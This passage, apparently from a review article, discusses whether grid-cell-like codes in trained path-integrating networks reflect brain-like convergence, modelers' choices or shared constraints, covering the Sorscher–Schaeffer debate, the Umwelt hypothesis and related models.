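The outcome therefore depends on the frequency at which the target has the most power. For a plain Gaussian bell curve of width $s$ and unit area, the transform is $e^{-s^2k^2/2}$, which is largest at $k=0$. This is a wave of infinite length, or in other words uniform activity with no pattern. A centre-surround profile behaves differently. Take a Gaussian of width $s$ and subtract another of width $2s$, both with unit area. The result is positive within about $1.9s$ of the centre and negative beyond, and its transform is

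$$\hat p(k)=e^{-s^2k^2/2}-e^{-2s^2k^2}$$

At $k=0$ the two terms cancel, so uniform activity doesn't grow at all. At high frequencies both terms vanish. In between there is a peak, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k^*=\frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4}{3}}\approx\frac{0.96}{s}$$

which corresponds to a wavelength of about $6.5s$. Three such waves at 60° to one another produce a hexagonal lattice whose spacing is $2/\sqrt3$ times the wavelength, or about $7.5s$. With $s$ = 12 cm, the firing fields would be about 91 cm apart.

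Nothing so far favours a hexagonal pattern. The target has the same profile in every direction, so waves in all directions grow at the same rate, and any mixture of them reproduces the target equally well. A unit could develop stripes, squares or an irregular pattern. Sorscher and colleagues got irregular patterns when they trained networks on centre-surround targets without restricting the sign of the activity.

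Requiring activity to be nonnegative breaks the tie in favor of hexagons. Stripes and squares have dips as deep as their peaks are high, but the sum of three waves at 60° can have tall, isolated peaks and shallow dips. If we scale all three patterns to the same overall strength, the dips reach −1.4 for stripes, −2 for squares and only −1.2 for hexagons, so hexagons come closest to staying above zero. Sorscher and colleagues make this precise by adding a mild penalty on negative activity and expanding it in powers of $g$. The first term that affects the pattern's shape is the cubic one, and it involves only sets of three waves whose directions and frequencies, treated as arrows, add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length can do that only if they form an equilateral triangle. Any other nonlinearity with such a cubic term has the same effect.

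The same theory offers an explanation of the square patterns. With a plain Gaussian target, the power peaks at zero frequency, but a network with many units needs other patterns too, and it uses the lowest frequencies that fit in the arena. In a square box, those are waves parallel to the walls, and two of them at right angles make a square lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues tested three kinds of network and found that each produced squares for broad Gaussian targets, irregular patterns for centre-surround targets, and hexagons once they added a nonnegativity constraint. One of the three, a single-layer network that compresses place-cell activity, produces hexagons even though it has no velocity input and doesn't path-integrate.

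The derivation also connects trained networks with older grid-cell models that theorists built by hand. They laid out neurons on a sheet and wired each one to excite its near neighbours and inhibit those further away. Hexagonal patterns of activity form spontaneously on such a sheet. Sorscher and colleagues show that their learning rule, with nonnegativity, has almost the same form as the equation for the activity in these models, with the similarity table $\Sigma$ in place of the hand-made connections. They see this as a unification, because it means that the patterns of the hand-built models are optimal for generating a place code. A less favourable reading is that both kinds of model are given their centre-surround structure, the hand-built ones through their wiring and the trained ones through their target.

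### The sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks that learn to path-integrate develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a square arena 2.2 m wide, using code from the earlier papers. They varied the architecture, nonlinearity, training algorithm, dropout, weight penalty and random starting point. They also varied the target, which could be Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or simulated place cells with a Gaussian or centre-surround profile.

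Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as a successful path integrator if its position error was below 10 cm. Their criterion for grid cells was lenient, requiring only one unit with a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one such unit. Some high-scoring units weren't periodic and had only a vaguely triangular shape. These proportions don't measure the odds that a randomly designed network will develop a lattice, because nobody can say what a random design would be. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced lattices, which if anything should have raised the number of networks with high-scoring units.

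The choice of target mattered most. Networks trained on coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place cells didn't form lattices, with or without a nonnegativity constraint. This conflicts with Cueva and Wei, who got square lattices from a coordinate target. The difference may come from regularization, since Cueva and Wei penalized activity, while Schaeffer and colleagues list only a weight penalty in their settings.

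Even among centre-surround targets, few produced lattices. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height. With a surround twice as wide as the centre, that profile is zero in the middle of the field and negative everywhere else, and its power peaks at zero frequency. Networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on it formed no lattices, as the theory predicts. They found that the code instead used a difference of softmaxes. A softmax rescales each bell curve so that the activities of all the simulated cells add up to 1, which makes the positive and negative parts cancel almost exactly, as in the example with unit areas. This target did produce lattices. The 2023 journal article by Sorscher and colleagues gives the softmax formula.

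Next, Schaeffer and colleagues varied the heights of the two Gaussians inside and outside the range in which the theory predicts lattices. None appeared outside it, which agrees with the theory. Inside it, most networks scored no better than smoothed noise. In a dense search of the most promising part of the range, one run out of 1,086 outscored the softmax networks. Its centre was 3.57 times as high as its surround, not far from the ratio of 4 in the worked example. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starting points scored poorly.

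Rats have several grid modules, but almost every trained network in the sweep had only one, and its lattice spacing increased with the width of the target. As the worked example shows, the spacing is a fixed multiple of $s$, so a modeler who chooses a width of 12 cm also sets the spacing at about 91 cm. When Schaeffer and colleagues swept the width in small steps to mimic a set of modules, the ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 seen in rats. So the networks don't predict the spacing of grid cells, and they don't explain the ratio between modules.

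In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells some of the variety of real ones. They kept the settings that had worked best, but gave each cell a random number of fields, four on average, and a random width between 6 cm and 1 m. The networks still located the animal accurately, but the lattices disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that grid cells disappear under realistic targets. But their experiment changed the typical width of the fields as well as their variety, which makes it less decisive. If every surround is twice as wide as its centre, a field width above about 29 cm implies a lattice spacing larger than the arena. About three quarters of the simulated cells had wider fields than that, and the theory would hardly predict a visible hexagonal lattice from such a population. A test with equally varied but narrower fields would better show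 whether variety itself prevents grid cells from forming.

### Several codes for one task, several tasks for one code

Schaeffer and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from these results that would hold even if some details turned out differently. Researchers who find brain-like units in a trained network often infer that the brain is solving the same problem they trained the network to solve. This inference can fail in two ways.

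Different problems can share a solution. A single-layer network that compresses place-cell activity produces hexagonal firing patterns without integrating any movements. Someone who saw only its units might wrongly conclude that it had learned path integration. Sorscher and colleagues agree, and cite the same kind of network as a counterexample.

The other is that one problem can have several solutions. Most of the 11,000 networks solved path integration without forming a lattice, so knowing for certain that the brain path-integrates wouldn't have been enough to predict grid cells. Which solution a learner finds depends on its other constraints. Schaeffer and colleagues mention several for the brain, including energy, the number of neurons, how other regions use the signal, and accidents of evolution. A network's constraints include the details of the error measure and the training algorithm.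 Schaeffer and colleagues call this an informal "no free lunch" result, meaning that a modeler who wants accurate predictions about the brain has to put in knowledge about the brain.

This is compatible with a good deal of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues expect any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to develop some representation of round red things, because the task requires one. They also cite models of vision and of inference in which whole populations, in brains and in networks, encode the abstract variables needed for a task. They object to claims about single units. A network that needs to represent two coordinates can spread them over thousands of units in countless ways, and nothing in the task favours the way rats do it. In terms of the four levels, they accept that a task can determine content but doubt that it determines unit tuning, except where its demands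 outweigh all other influences, and they say path integration isn't demanding enough for that.

This is consistent with the contravariance principle, that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. The task in the sweep used a single small arena, so one could argue that it was easy and that a harder version would leave fewer codes. Schaeffer and colleagues more or less accept this, suggesting that lattices might be necessary for a code with an enormous range and built-in error correction.

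### The exchange of 2022 and 2023

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied within a few months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They read the critics as claiming that lattices are more fragile than earlier work had reported, and they assessed the sweep against their own published theory. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had mainly argued that the theory already covered the sweep's results.

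This defence has some merit. The theory predicts that coordinates, plain Gaussians and equal-height differences won't produce hexagons, and they didn't, which supports the theory. But a theory that predicts hexagons from the spectrum of the target is no longer a theory about path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues make this their main point. They say they accused researchers of picking an improbable target in order to get lattices and then presenting the lattices as a natural result of learning to path-integrate, not just of fine-tuning.

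A careful reader of the 2023 article could have found that its result depends on a centre-surround target, but someone who read only the summary would have come away with a much stronger claim. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the article leaves this target out of its highlights, summary and introduction. The summary also claims to explain why hexagonal grids are "ubiquitous in path-integrator circuits". But a short blurb on the article's first page calls centre-surround outputs essential, and the discussion lists them as one of two added constraints. The 2019 paper had already reported that the patterns depend sensitively on the shape of the target.

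The other disagreements are about what happens when one runs the networks, and both sides have published code and simulations.

The first concerns Gaussian targets, which matter because they look more like real place cells and because lattices from Gaussians would mean that many more targets work. Sorscher and colleagues released new code in which Gaussian targets lead to square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network, like that of Banino and colleagues, with 50% dropout. When they lowered the dropout, the lattices disappeared and path integration was no worse. Switching to a different training algorithm had the same effect. They also tested the simpler recurrent network with Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, using tanh and ReLU. None of these networks had more lattice-like units than smoothed noise would. They add that an independent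 group saw no lattices from Gaussian targets until it added another requirement. On present evidence, Gaussian targets can lead to square lattices with the right training settings, but path integration doesn't require those settings.

Researchers also dispute how precisely the width of a centre-surround target must be set. The original sweep covered 8 to 20 cm, and lattices vanished at some widths. Sorscher and colleagues replied that lattices are robust, and showed results for 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units, in case their smaller networks of 1,024 had been the problem, and again found strong sensitivity. These results are compatible, since lattices can be stable within a narrow band of widths and vanish outside it. Some sensitivity is also expected. At 20 cm the predicted spacing is about 1.5 m, so the arena holds barely one and a half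 periods, which makes a lattice hard to form and detect.

The third disagreement is about nonnegativity, which the theory predicts will favour hexagons over squares. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from tanh to ReLU, using the target that works best, hexagonal scores rose, but square scores rose even more, and the same networks contained clear examples of both. They trained these networks 20 times longer than Sorscher and colleagues did, so more training is unlikely to remove the squares. This is a problem for the theory, though perhaps not a surprising one. The derivation assumes a mild penalty and a single unit, whereas ReLU prevents negative activity completely and a network has thousands of units that must jointly reproduce the target.

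Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the theory assumes each unit's activity is a fixed function of position from the start, although a recurrent network has to learn that relationship. The theory further assumes that the output weights adapt much faster than the units do, and that no two units have overlapping maps, while cells in a real grid module overlap heavily. They say that the theory, applied literally to 4,096 units and a broad spectrum, would probably predict hundreds of different spacings, whereas rodents have a handful. They call the theory "occasionally suggestive" as a description of what trained networks do.

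That seems a little harsh. The theory correctly predicts where lattices won't appear, explains why the width of the target sets the spacing, and identifies the settings near which hexagons do appear. Others have also obtained such hexagons. *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* describes them in a network trained on place-cell targets in three environments. But the theory can't guarantee a lattice, even when its conditions hold. Both sides now accept that learning to path-integrate isn't enough by itself to produce one.

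### Whether real place cells fit the theory

If the similarity depends on the target, the case for shared codes depends on whether the brain has something like that target. Place cells in the hippocampus are the obvious candidate, because grid cells send signals there. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked two of the theory's assumptions against recordings.

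One assumption is that the similarity of the place code at two positions depends only on the displacement between them. On the 12-position track, the codes at positions 2 and 3 would have to be exactly as similar as those at positions 7 and 8. Without this assumption, the waves in the derivation are no longer the patterns that grow. Place cells cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards, which already gave reason to doubt it. Schaeffer and colleagues took place-cell activity from 320 imaging sessions recorded by another laboratory. For each session, they computed the table of similarities and measured its distance from the nearest table that satisfies the assumption. Any small sample of cells will deviate somewhat from the assumption, so for comparison they drew samples of the same size from 15,000 artificial place cells designed to satisfy it.

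The real and artificial populations deviated differently from the ideal. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5 times in 100,000 on one measure and far less often on the other. In the four sessions shown, the patterns that would grow fastest aren't periodic. This is good evidence that the artificial cells are a poor model of real ones. It doesn't tell us how large a deviation the theory could tolerate, because a significance test measures how sure we can be of a difference, not how much the difference matters. One could find out by training networks on the recorded activity itself and looking for lattices.

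The other assumption is the centre-surround profile. Firing rates can't be negative, and recordings of place cells show no suppressed ring around the field. Sorscher and colleagues instead interpret the surround as part of the input to place cells, with grid cells exciting the place cells whose fields are nearest and inhibiting their neighbours. In that case the ring should appear in a cell's membrane voltage, which changes even when the cell doesn't fire. Schaeffer and colleagues collected voltage traces from three published studies and found no dip next to the fields. They inspected selected cells and didn't run a statistical test, but a surround strong enough to shape the whole code should probably have been visible.

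The theory could still hold if the target corresponds only to the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells, with other inputs masking the surround, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no data or method that could test this. Sorscher and colleagues also describe their training procedure as a way to search for circuits that path-integrate, not as a model of how grid cells develop. If so, the target needn't exist in the brain, but the hexagonal patterns the search produces are then weaker evidence about why rats have them.

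### Models built by people who know the brain

Trained networks are less independent of rat brains than the argument for convergence assumes, because the people who designed the networks had read about grid cells.

Modelers' knowledge of grid cells can enter a model in several places. They drew on it to choose constraints, such as nonnegative activity, and to measure success, since the grid score was invented for rats. It also affects when they stop looking. Someone who tries twenty targets, computes the grid score for each and publishes the best has in effect run a second training process, with grid cells as its goal. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the field's practice in roughly these terms, as researchers using grid cells as an unstated part of their own loss function. This can happen without bad faith. Modelers normally revise a model that doesn't fit the data, and this is a problem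 only if they later present the fit as a discovery.

Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether these networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells if nobody had already recorded them. They think it highly improbable, and the sweep supports that view. A researcher in 2004 who trained a path-integrating network on a plain target would most likely have seen accurate tracking and no lattices, or at best the square patterns that Cueva and Wei found. The researcher would have had no reason to try a difference of softmaxes, because it doesn't improve path integration. Olah and colleagues also wanted to see discoveries made first in networks and then in brains, as evidence for universality.

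The modelers did not, however, build in every feature of the result. A centre-surround target contains a length, which reappears as the spacing of the lattice, but it contains no preferred directions. The six-fold symmetry comes from combining the target with nonnegativity, and nobody specified it unit by unit. Neurons' firing rates are also nonnegative, so a model that links nonnegativity to hexagons connects two facts about the brain, which is useful even if the modeler already knew both. The charge of circularity is strongest for the spacing, weaker for the hexagonal shape, and weakest for the ability to path-integrate, which the networks learned from the task.

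A model built with knowledge of the brain can still be tested. The hand-wired models of grid cells, one of which Fiete co-developed, had the lattice built in, so they can't explain why it exists. But they implied that cells in a module should keep the same relations to one another in every environment and behavioural state. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, experimenters later confirmed this, even in sleeping animals. A trained network could gain the same kind of support if it correctly predicted something about grid cells that its builders didn't know when they chose the target.

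## The case that shared constraints explain the similarity

Brains may share some of the constraints that modelers build into networks. Nonnegative activity is one example, but nobody has found a centre-surround target in the hippocampus, though modelers have built one into networks. According to the shared constraints position, a match that comes from shared tasks, inputs, bodies or resource limits is real even if a modeler chose the network's constraints, but it isn't universal.

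*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this position. The term *Umwelt* goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who believed that every living creature inhabits its own world, which depends on its physiology, behaviour and surroundings and which only that creature experiences (Feiten, 2022, *Jakob von Uexküll’s Concept of Umwelt*). Bosch and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the part of reality that a system can sense, understand and act on. By this definition a network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective. They hypothesise that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, so two systems share representations to the extent that their Umwelts overlap.

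### One optimum or many

Bosch and colleagues take their opponents to believe that one way of representing the world is best for every system, and that all systems would reach it with enough data and capacity. On this view, if two systems differ, at least one still has something to learn, and whatever they don't share is error or noise. This is sometimes called the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

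They propose instead that there are many local optima, each a compromise between competing demands. Sharp eyesight helps some predators hunt, but it requires a lot of brain tissue. A human brain would have to be about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as accurately as its centre. An animal that has to flee may do better with a fast, blurry detector, so neither visual system is an unfinished version of the other.

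If differences are compromises, they should follow a pattern, and Bosch and colleagues cite many that do. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. The evolutionary distance between species predicts how similar their brain connectivity patterns are. People can develop brain regions that specialize in reading or Pokémon through experience. Standard image-recognition networks rely on texture, while people rely on shape.

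One item on their list, the differences between networks that vary only in their random starting point, fits badly. These networks have the same architecture, data and objective, so their Umwelts can't explain the differences. The same is true of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained. Constraints apparently narrow the range of codes but leave some of the choice to chance. Probably few people hold the opposing view in such a strict form, too. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information, so they needn't expect bees, which can't see red, to represent it.

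### Mirrors of the world or maps for action

The two pictures rest on different accounts of what a world model is for. A realist holds that the world has one structure, independent of any observer, and that a good world model corresponds to it. This gives a simple explanation of why systems that learned separately resemble each other. A pragmatist judges a world model by its usefulness and expects it to capture only the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and how it could catch it, but doesn't need to know the position of every particle. For a pragmatist, vision and language models resemble each other because both have to represent the same coarse causes to perform well.

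The nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons, is an extreme case of a useful model that represents very little of the world. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings of 109 neurons in a worm that could not move. The neural activity still followed loops that correspond to crawling forward, reversing and turning. They interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements that contains little about its surroundings.

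Bosch and colleagues prefer pragmatism because it suits how neuroscientists work, and they don't claim to have settled the philosophical question. Even if realism is correct, it gives a reason to expect spatial codes to share content, but not tuning. A realist can say that a rat really is at position 7 and still accept that a place code and a grid code represent this fact equally well.

### A narrow sample of networks

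The shared constraints view also has to explain why so many different networks match human brains. Bosch and colleagues answer that the networks aren't very different. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures, often with the human visual system in mind. Researchers have therefore studied only human-centred systems and can't tell from these how far the agreement extends to others.

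*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) supports part of this charge. It compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and reports that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training reflects shared architecture and shared data rather than a common model of reality. That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because training could remove one kind of similarity and add another, and a single similarity score wouldn't distinguish the two.

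In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of the same vision model from scratch on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images and 10 million microscope images of cells. They then gave each model photographs that people had viewed during brain recordings, and predicted the brain activity from weighted sums of the model's units. The model trained on everyday photographs gave the best predictions in most of the brain regions they examined. Training also improved the other two models' predictions, and these models partly converged with early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple image statistics common to all three kinds of picture are enough for early visual representations to begin forming.

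This is roughly what partial overlap would produce. However, the test photographs resembled only one model's training data, which gave that model an advantage. Supporters of convergence also make a claim about what happens with more data and capacity, whereas Raugel and colleagues compared the three kinds of image at a single model size and amount of data. It would favour convergence if the gap closed as the models grew, but Bosch and colleagues would have a much stronger case if it remained.

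### What the view predicts for spatial codes

Bosch and colleagues argue mainly from vision and language, but we can work out what their view implies for position. The grid code from the earlier track can distinguish 60 positions with 12 units in three modules, but 60 arbitrary combinations of the same units could do this too. The grid code has an advantage only if the system must update its estimate of its position from its own movements. For a step to the right, a system with arbitrary combinations has to learn 59 transitions, one for each pair of neighbouring positions, while a system with the grid code has to learn only 12, one for each unit. With 60 units, the system could give each position its own unit and wouldn't need combinations.

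Dorrell and Whittington found a similar pattern when they computed the best nonnegative codes numerically. When there are more neurons than positions, place cells are best whether or not the system path-integrates. When neurons are scarce and the readout is nonlinear, the best code for position alone has randomly scattered fields, and adding path integration makes several grid modules best. So systems that move on a surface, sense their own motion and have few units relative to the number of positions should share a grid code, and this similarity should disappear when one of these conditions changes.

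| Case | Convergence | Modelers' choices | Shared constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, self-motion, few units | Same code in all capable systems | Lattice only if the target favours one | Same grid code |
| Many more units | Closer agreement | No change unless the target changes | Place cells, no grid cells |
| No self-motion | Same code in all capable systems | No change unless the target changes | Scattered fields, no aligned modules |
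| Different senses or habits | Differences shrink with ability | No prediction for animals | Lasting differences that follow senses or habits |
| Designer knows nothing of grid cells | Lattice once the tasks are demanding enough | No lattice | Lattice if the constraints hold |

The convergence column gives the strong version of that view, which covers geometry and tuning. A version that covers only content predicts just that one can read out position from each system, which nobody disputes for systems that have to track their own position.

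The last row separates the constraints view from the modelers' choices view, but the sweep of 11,000 networks doesn't decide between them. The accuracy that Schaeffer and colleagues required corresponds to roughly 480 distinguishable positions, one for each 10 cm square of their arena, and their networks typically had 1,024 units. By this rough count, units were not scarce, so the absence of lattices is not evidence against the constraints view. By the same count, the hexagons of Sorscher and colleagues are weak evidence for it. Their networks had 4,096 units in the same arena, so the lattices are very unlikely to have come from a shortage of units, and the centre-surround target is a better explanation.

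### Changing how an animal looks around

A simulation shows how much can depend on a single constraint. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, moved a virtual rat around a textured room and fed what it saw to a layered network. The network learned to extract whatever changes most slowly. Each output $y$ minimizes

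$$\Delta(y)=\langle\dot y^2\rangle_t$$

its mean squared rate of change, while keeping a fixed variance (so that it can't simply stay constant) and remaining uncorrelated with the other outputs. A last step made the activity sparse. When the rat turned its head quickly compared with how fast it moved, position was the slow variable and the network developed place cells. When it turned slowly, the network developed head-direction cells. When it kept looking at one spot on the wall for a while as it moved, the network developed spatial-view cells, which fire when the animal looks at a particular location. Only the movement pattern differed.

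Franzius and colleagues suggested that the last pattern suits primates, in which experimenters had already reported view cells. In *Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation*, Piza, Corrigan and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus of two marmosets, small monkeys that are active by day, as the animals foraged in a maze. Of 204 probably excitatory cells, 76% responded to where the animal was facing and 32% to where it was. When the researchers modelled the effects of view, head direction and place together, no cell encoded place alone. Yet they could use 20 cells to identify which of four regions a marmoset occupied, with 45% accuracy for one animal and 49% for the other (chance was 25%). So the marmoset hippocampus carries some of the same information as a rat's, but its cells are mostly tuned differently. Piza and colleagues attribute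 the difference to daylight vision, and *A Theory and Model of Scene Representations With Hippocampal Spatial View Cells* gives a similar explanation for primates in general.

The evidence does not fit this explanation neatly. *Spatial encoding in primate hippocampus during free navigation* reports that marmosets on linear tracks have place cells that closely resemble those of other mammals, so the task may matter as much as the species. The marmosets' behaviour also does not quite match the simulation. They kept their heads steady relative to their bodies while travelling and made 80% of their rapid head movements while stationary, compared with 14% for rats. Running the model on recorded marmoset movements could test the link.

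### Naming the constraint afterwards

Any two systems share some constraints and differ in others, so once we know whether their codes match, we can find a shared or differing constraint to explain the result. For example, *How the evolution of air breathing shaped hippocampal function* describes clear place cells and grid cells in bats, without the theta oscillations that some models had treated as necessary for both. It proposes that bats lost this brain rhythm because echolocation replaced smell for finding direction. That may be correct, but if bats had kept the rhythm, one could have explained it by the need to navigate, which they share with rats.

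Grid-like signals outside physical space raise the same problem. Pezzulo and colleagues review studies in which rats changed the pitch of a sound, macaques weighed the size of a reward against its probability, and people judged fictional characters by competence and popularity. In the rats, some cells that act as place or grid cells during navigation fired at particular pitches. In the other two studies, neural activity varied with a six-fold rhythm as the direction of "travel" through the abstract space changed, which is consistent with a grid code. None of these subjects was moving across a surface. A defender of shared constraints could reply that any two continuous quantities form a kind of surface. Or they could argue, like Pezzulo and colleagues, that a circuit that evolved for navigation took on other uses, in which case the constraints that shaped the code no longer need to be present.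 Pezzulo and colleagues also note that grid activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating, which again points to evolution. Bosch and colleagues count both evolutionary and lifetime constraints, so a defender can choose between them after seeing the result.

The view is testable only if its proponents name the constraints and the level of match before anyone looks at the codes. It would then count against the view if systems under the same constraints kept developing different codes, beyond what random starting points can explain, or if systems without one of those constraints developed the same code anyway. The single-layer networks that compress place-cell activity seem to do the latter, since they form hexagons without any self-motion. But Dorrell and Whittington point out that these networks' lattices fall into two groups turned 30° from each other, unlike those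 of a real module, and that adding path integration aligns them. So the prediction that self-motion is necessary holds up for aligned modules but not for hexagons alone. Most theories of this kind also predicted regular lattices in three dimensions, where recordings seem to show scattered fields instead.

### Representations that all animals may share

Bosch and colleagues find it plausible that all animals share representations of certain basic features, such as solid objects that block the way. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but all of them can reveal these objects. They say they disagree with their opponents about how common and how important shared representations are.

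This brings Bosch and colleagues close to the convergence view on content. An obstacle that several senses can each detect meets the redundancy condition in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and the theorem already makes agreement depend on what the agents observe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* distinguishes a modest reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which models converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations, from a reading on which they recover reality itself. Bosch and colleagues could accept the modest reading for systems whose observations overlap. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that how much content two systems must share depends on what the available evidence leaves ambiguous and on which distinctions their interaction requires. For example, two robots that have to meet in the same half of a track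 need to agree on which half they are in, but not on exact positions.

The two sides disagree more about scale. Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't develop human representations, because its body and needs would be different. They also consider an enormous model that contains every Umwelt at once, and predict that only parts of it would resemble any one animal. If such a model existed, though, supporters of convergence could fairly say that one sufficiently capable learner had acquired what all the others know. Even then, the agreement would be only in content, since a bat and a rat may both represent a wall without having any cells that respond to it in the same way.

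## Which requirements are enough to produce grid codes

If shared constraints explain grid cells, imposing those constraints should produce grids even without the centre-surround target. Several groups have tried this. Their lists of requirements overlap a good deal, but their models differ in how much of the grid system they reproduce. A single hexagonal module is fairly easy to produce, but getting several modules, as in rats, is much harder.

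### Sixty positions from twelve units

On the earlier track, modules of three, four and five units distinguish 60 positions, because a combination of active units repeats only when all three modules have completed whole cycles. Position 38, for example, leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 4 and 5, so the active units are A2, B2 and C3. The advantage over a place code grows quickly as units are added, and 23 units in modules of three, five, seven and eight distinguish 840 positions.

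The best modules have cycle lengths with no common factor. Three modules of four units have 64 possible combinations, but if they all advance together, they return to the start after four steps and never reach the other 60. Modules of two, four and six units repeat after 12 steps, which is no better than a place code with the same number of units.

The code is also fragile when the animal uses every combination. If noise shifts module B from B2 to B3 at position 38, the active units become A2, B3 and C3, which is the combination for position 23, so the estimate is off by 15 positions. Errors are easier to detect if the animal visits only positions 0 to 11. Any two of these positions differ in at least two modules, so a slip in one module always produces an unused combination. A circuit could detect the error and wait for a landmark.

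This argument explains why an animal might benefit from several modules, but it assumes that units are periodic, and it can't explain hexagons, which don't exist in one dimension. A theory of why grid cells exist has to start from units that could have any rate map.

### One rule for each step

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, start from the update rule. If $g(x)$ lists the activity of all units at position $x$, they require that for every displacement $d$ there is a matrix $W(d)$ with

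$$g(x+d)=W(d)\,g(x)$$

at every position $x$. On the track, the matrix for one step to the right moves activity from A0 to A1, from A1 to A2, and so on. The same matrix works everywhere. If the 60 positions had arbitrary combinations of the 12 units instead, no such matrix would normally exist, because what it does to 12 independent patterns fixes it completely, and the remaining patterns would have to come out right by luck.

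The condition restricts what rate maps can look like. In the simplest case, heading, two units with activities $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$ satisfy it because a turn through a given angle rotates the pair of activities in the same way from any starting direction. Larger populations can add more waves, but each frequency takes up two dimensions of activity, so $N$ units can contain at most $N/2$ frequencies. In two dimensions, every unit's rate map must be a sum of plane waves from this limited set. The condition alone doesn't favour grids, because random sums of these waves also satisfy it and have no recognisable pattern.

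Dorrell and colleagues add two more requirements. The biological one is that activity is nonnegative and that each unit's average squared activity is fixed. The functional one is that the code should keep positions distinguishable, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\iint e^{-\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,\chi(x,x')\,p(x)\,p(x')\,dx\,dx'$$

The exponential is close to 1 when two positions have nearly the same activity pattern and close to 0 when their patterns are much further apart than $\sigma$. The factor $\chi$ is small for positions closer together than a length $l$, since an animal rarely needs to distinguish spots a millimetre apart. The factor $p$ is how often the animal visits a position, and it falls off over a length $L$. There are no place cells or coordinates to reproduce.

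Lattices arise because each unit's activity must be nonnegative and the population has a limited number of frequencies. A cosine dips to −1, so it needs a constant of 1 added to it to stay nonnegative. This constant uses some of the unit's limited activity but doesn't help distinguish positions, because it is the same everywhere. Adding a second wave at twice the frequency reduces the constant needed, since $\cos\theta+0.35\cos2\theta$ dips only to −0.71. Adding further multiples reduces it more and produces a row of sharp bumps, or a lattice of them in two dimensions. There are too few frequencies for every unit to have its own set, but many units can use the same frequencies and be shifted relative to one another, which makes them a grid module.

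The two lengths then make the lattice hexagonal. Waves much longer than $L$ barely vary over the area the animal visits, and waves much shorter than $l$ separate positions that don't need separating. The useful frequencies lie in a ring between these limits. The hexagonal lattice packs more densely than any other, so it fits the most frequencies into the ring.

Finally, $\sigma$ produces several modules. Once two positions are well separated, separating them further hardly lowers the loss, so the most useful frequencies are those that distinguish pairs the population still encodes similarly. Frequencies in a simple ratio, such as 3 to 2, repeat together at many positions, much as modules of two, four and six units do on the track. Nonnegativity favours frequencies within a unit that are multiples of one another, but the loss favours unrelated frequencies across the population. Several modules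 with unrelated spacings satisfy both. When Dorrell and colleagues optimized the code numerically, every unit ended up in one of three roughly hexagonal modules.

The ring of useful frequencies has the same effect as the peak in the spectrum of a centre-surround target, but it comes from how finely the animal needs to resolve space and how far it ranges. The modeler still has to choose $l$, $L$ and $\sigma$. The range is essential. Dorrell and colleagues find that in a space that wraps around and that the animal visits evenly, the lowest frequencies work best, which produces place cells, with one field per unit.

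All of this concerns which code is best. Whether a learner would find it is a separate matter, which takes trained networks to answer.

### Codes that preserve distance

*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* adds a different requirement to recurrent networks: equal steps should change the activity by equal amounts in every direction. For small displacements,

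$$\lVert g(x+d)-g(x)\rVert\approx s\lVert d\rVert$$

with $s$ a constant. The network meets this condition by construction, because it divides the velocity input by the size of the change that a movement in that direction would cause. Training then minimizes two losses. One is the error in reproducing Gaussian place cells from weighted sums of the units, with nonnegative weights, and the other is the error in predicting the next activity pattern from the current one and the movement. Hexagonal patterns appeared in linear networks and in nonlinear ones, including networks whose units can take negative values.

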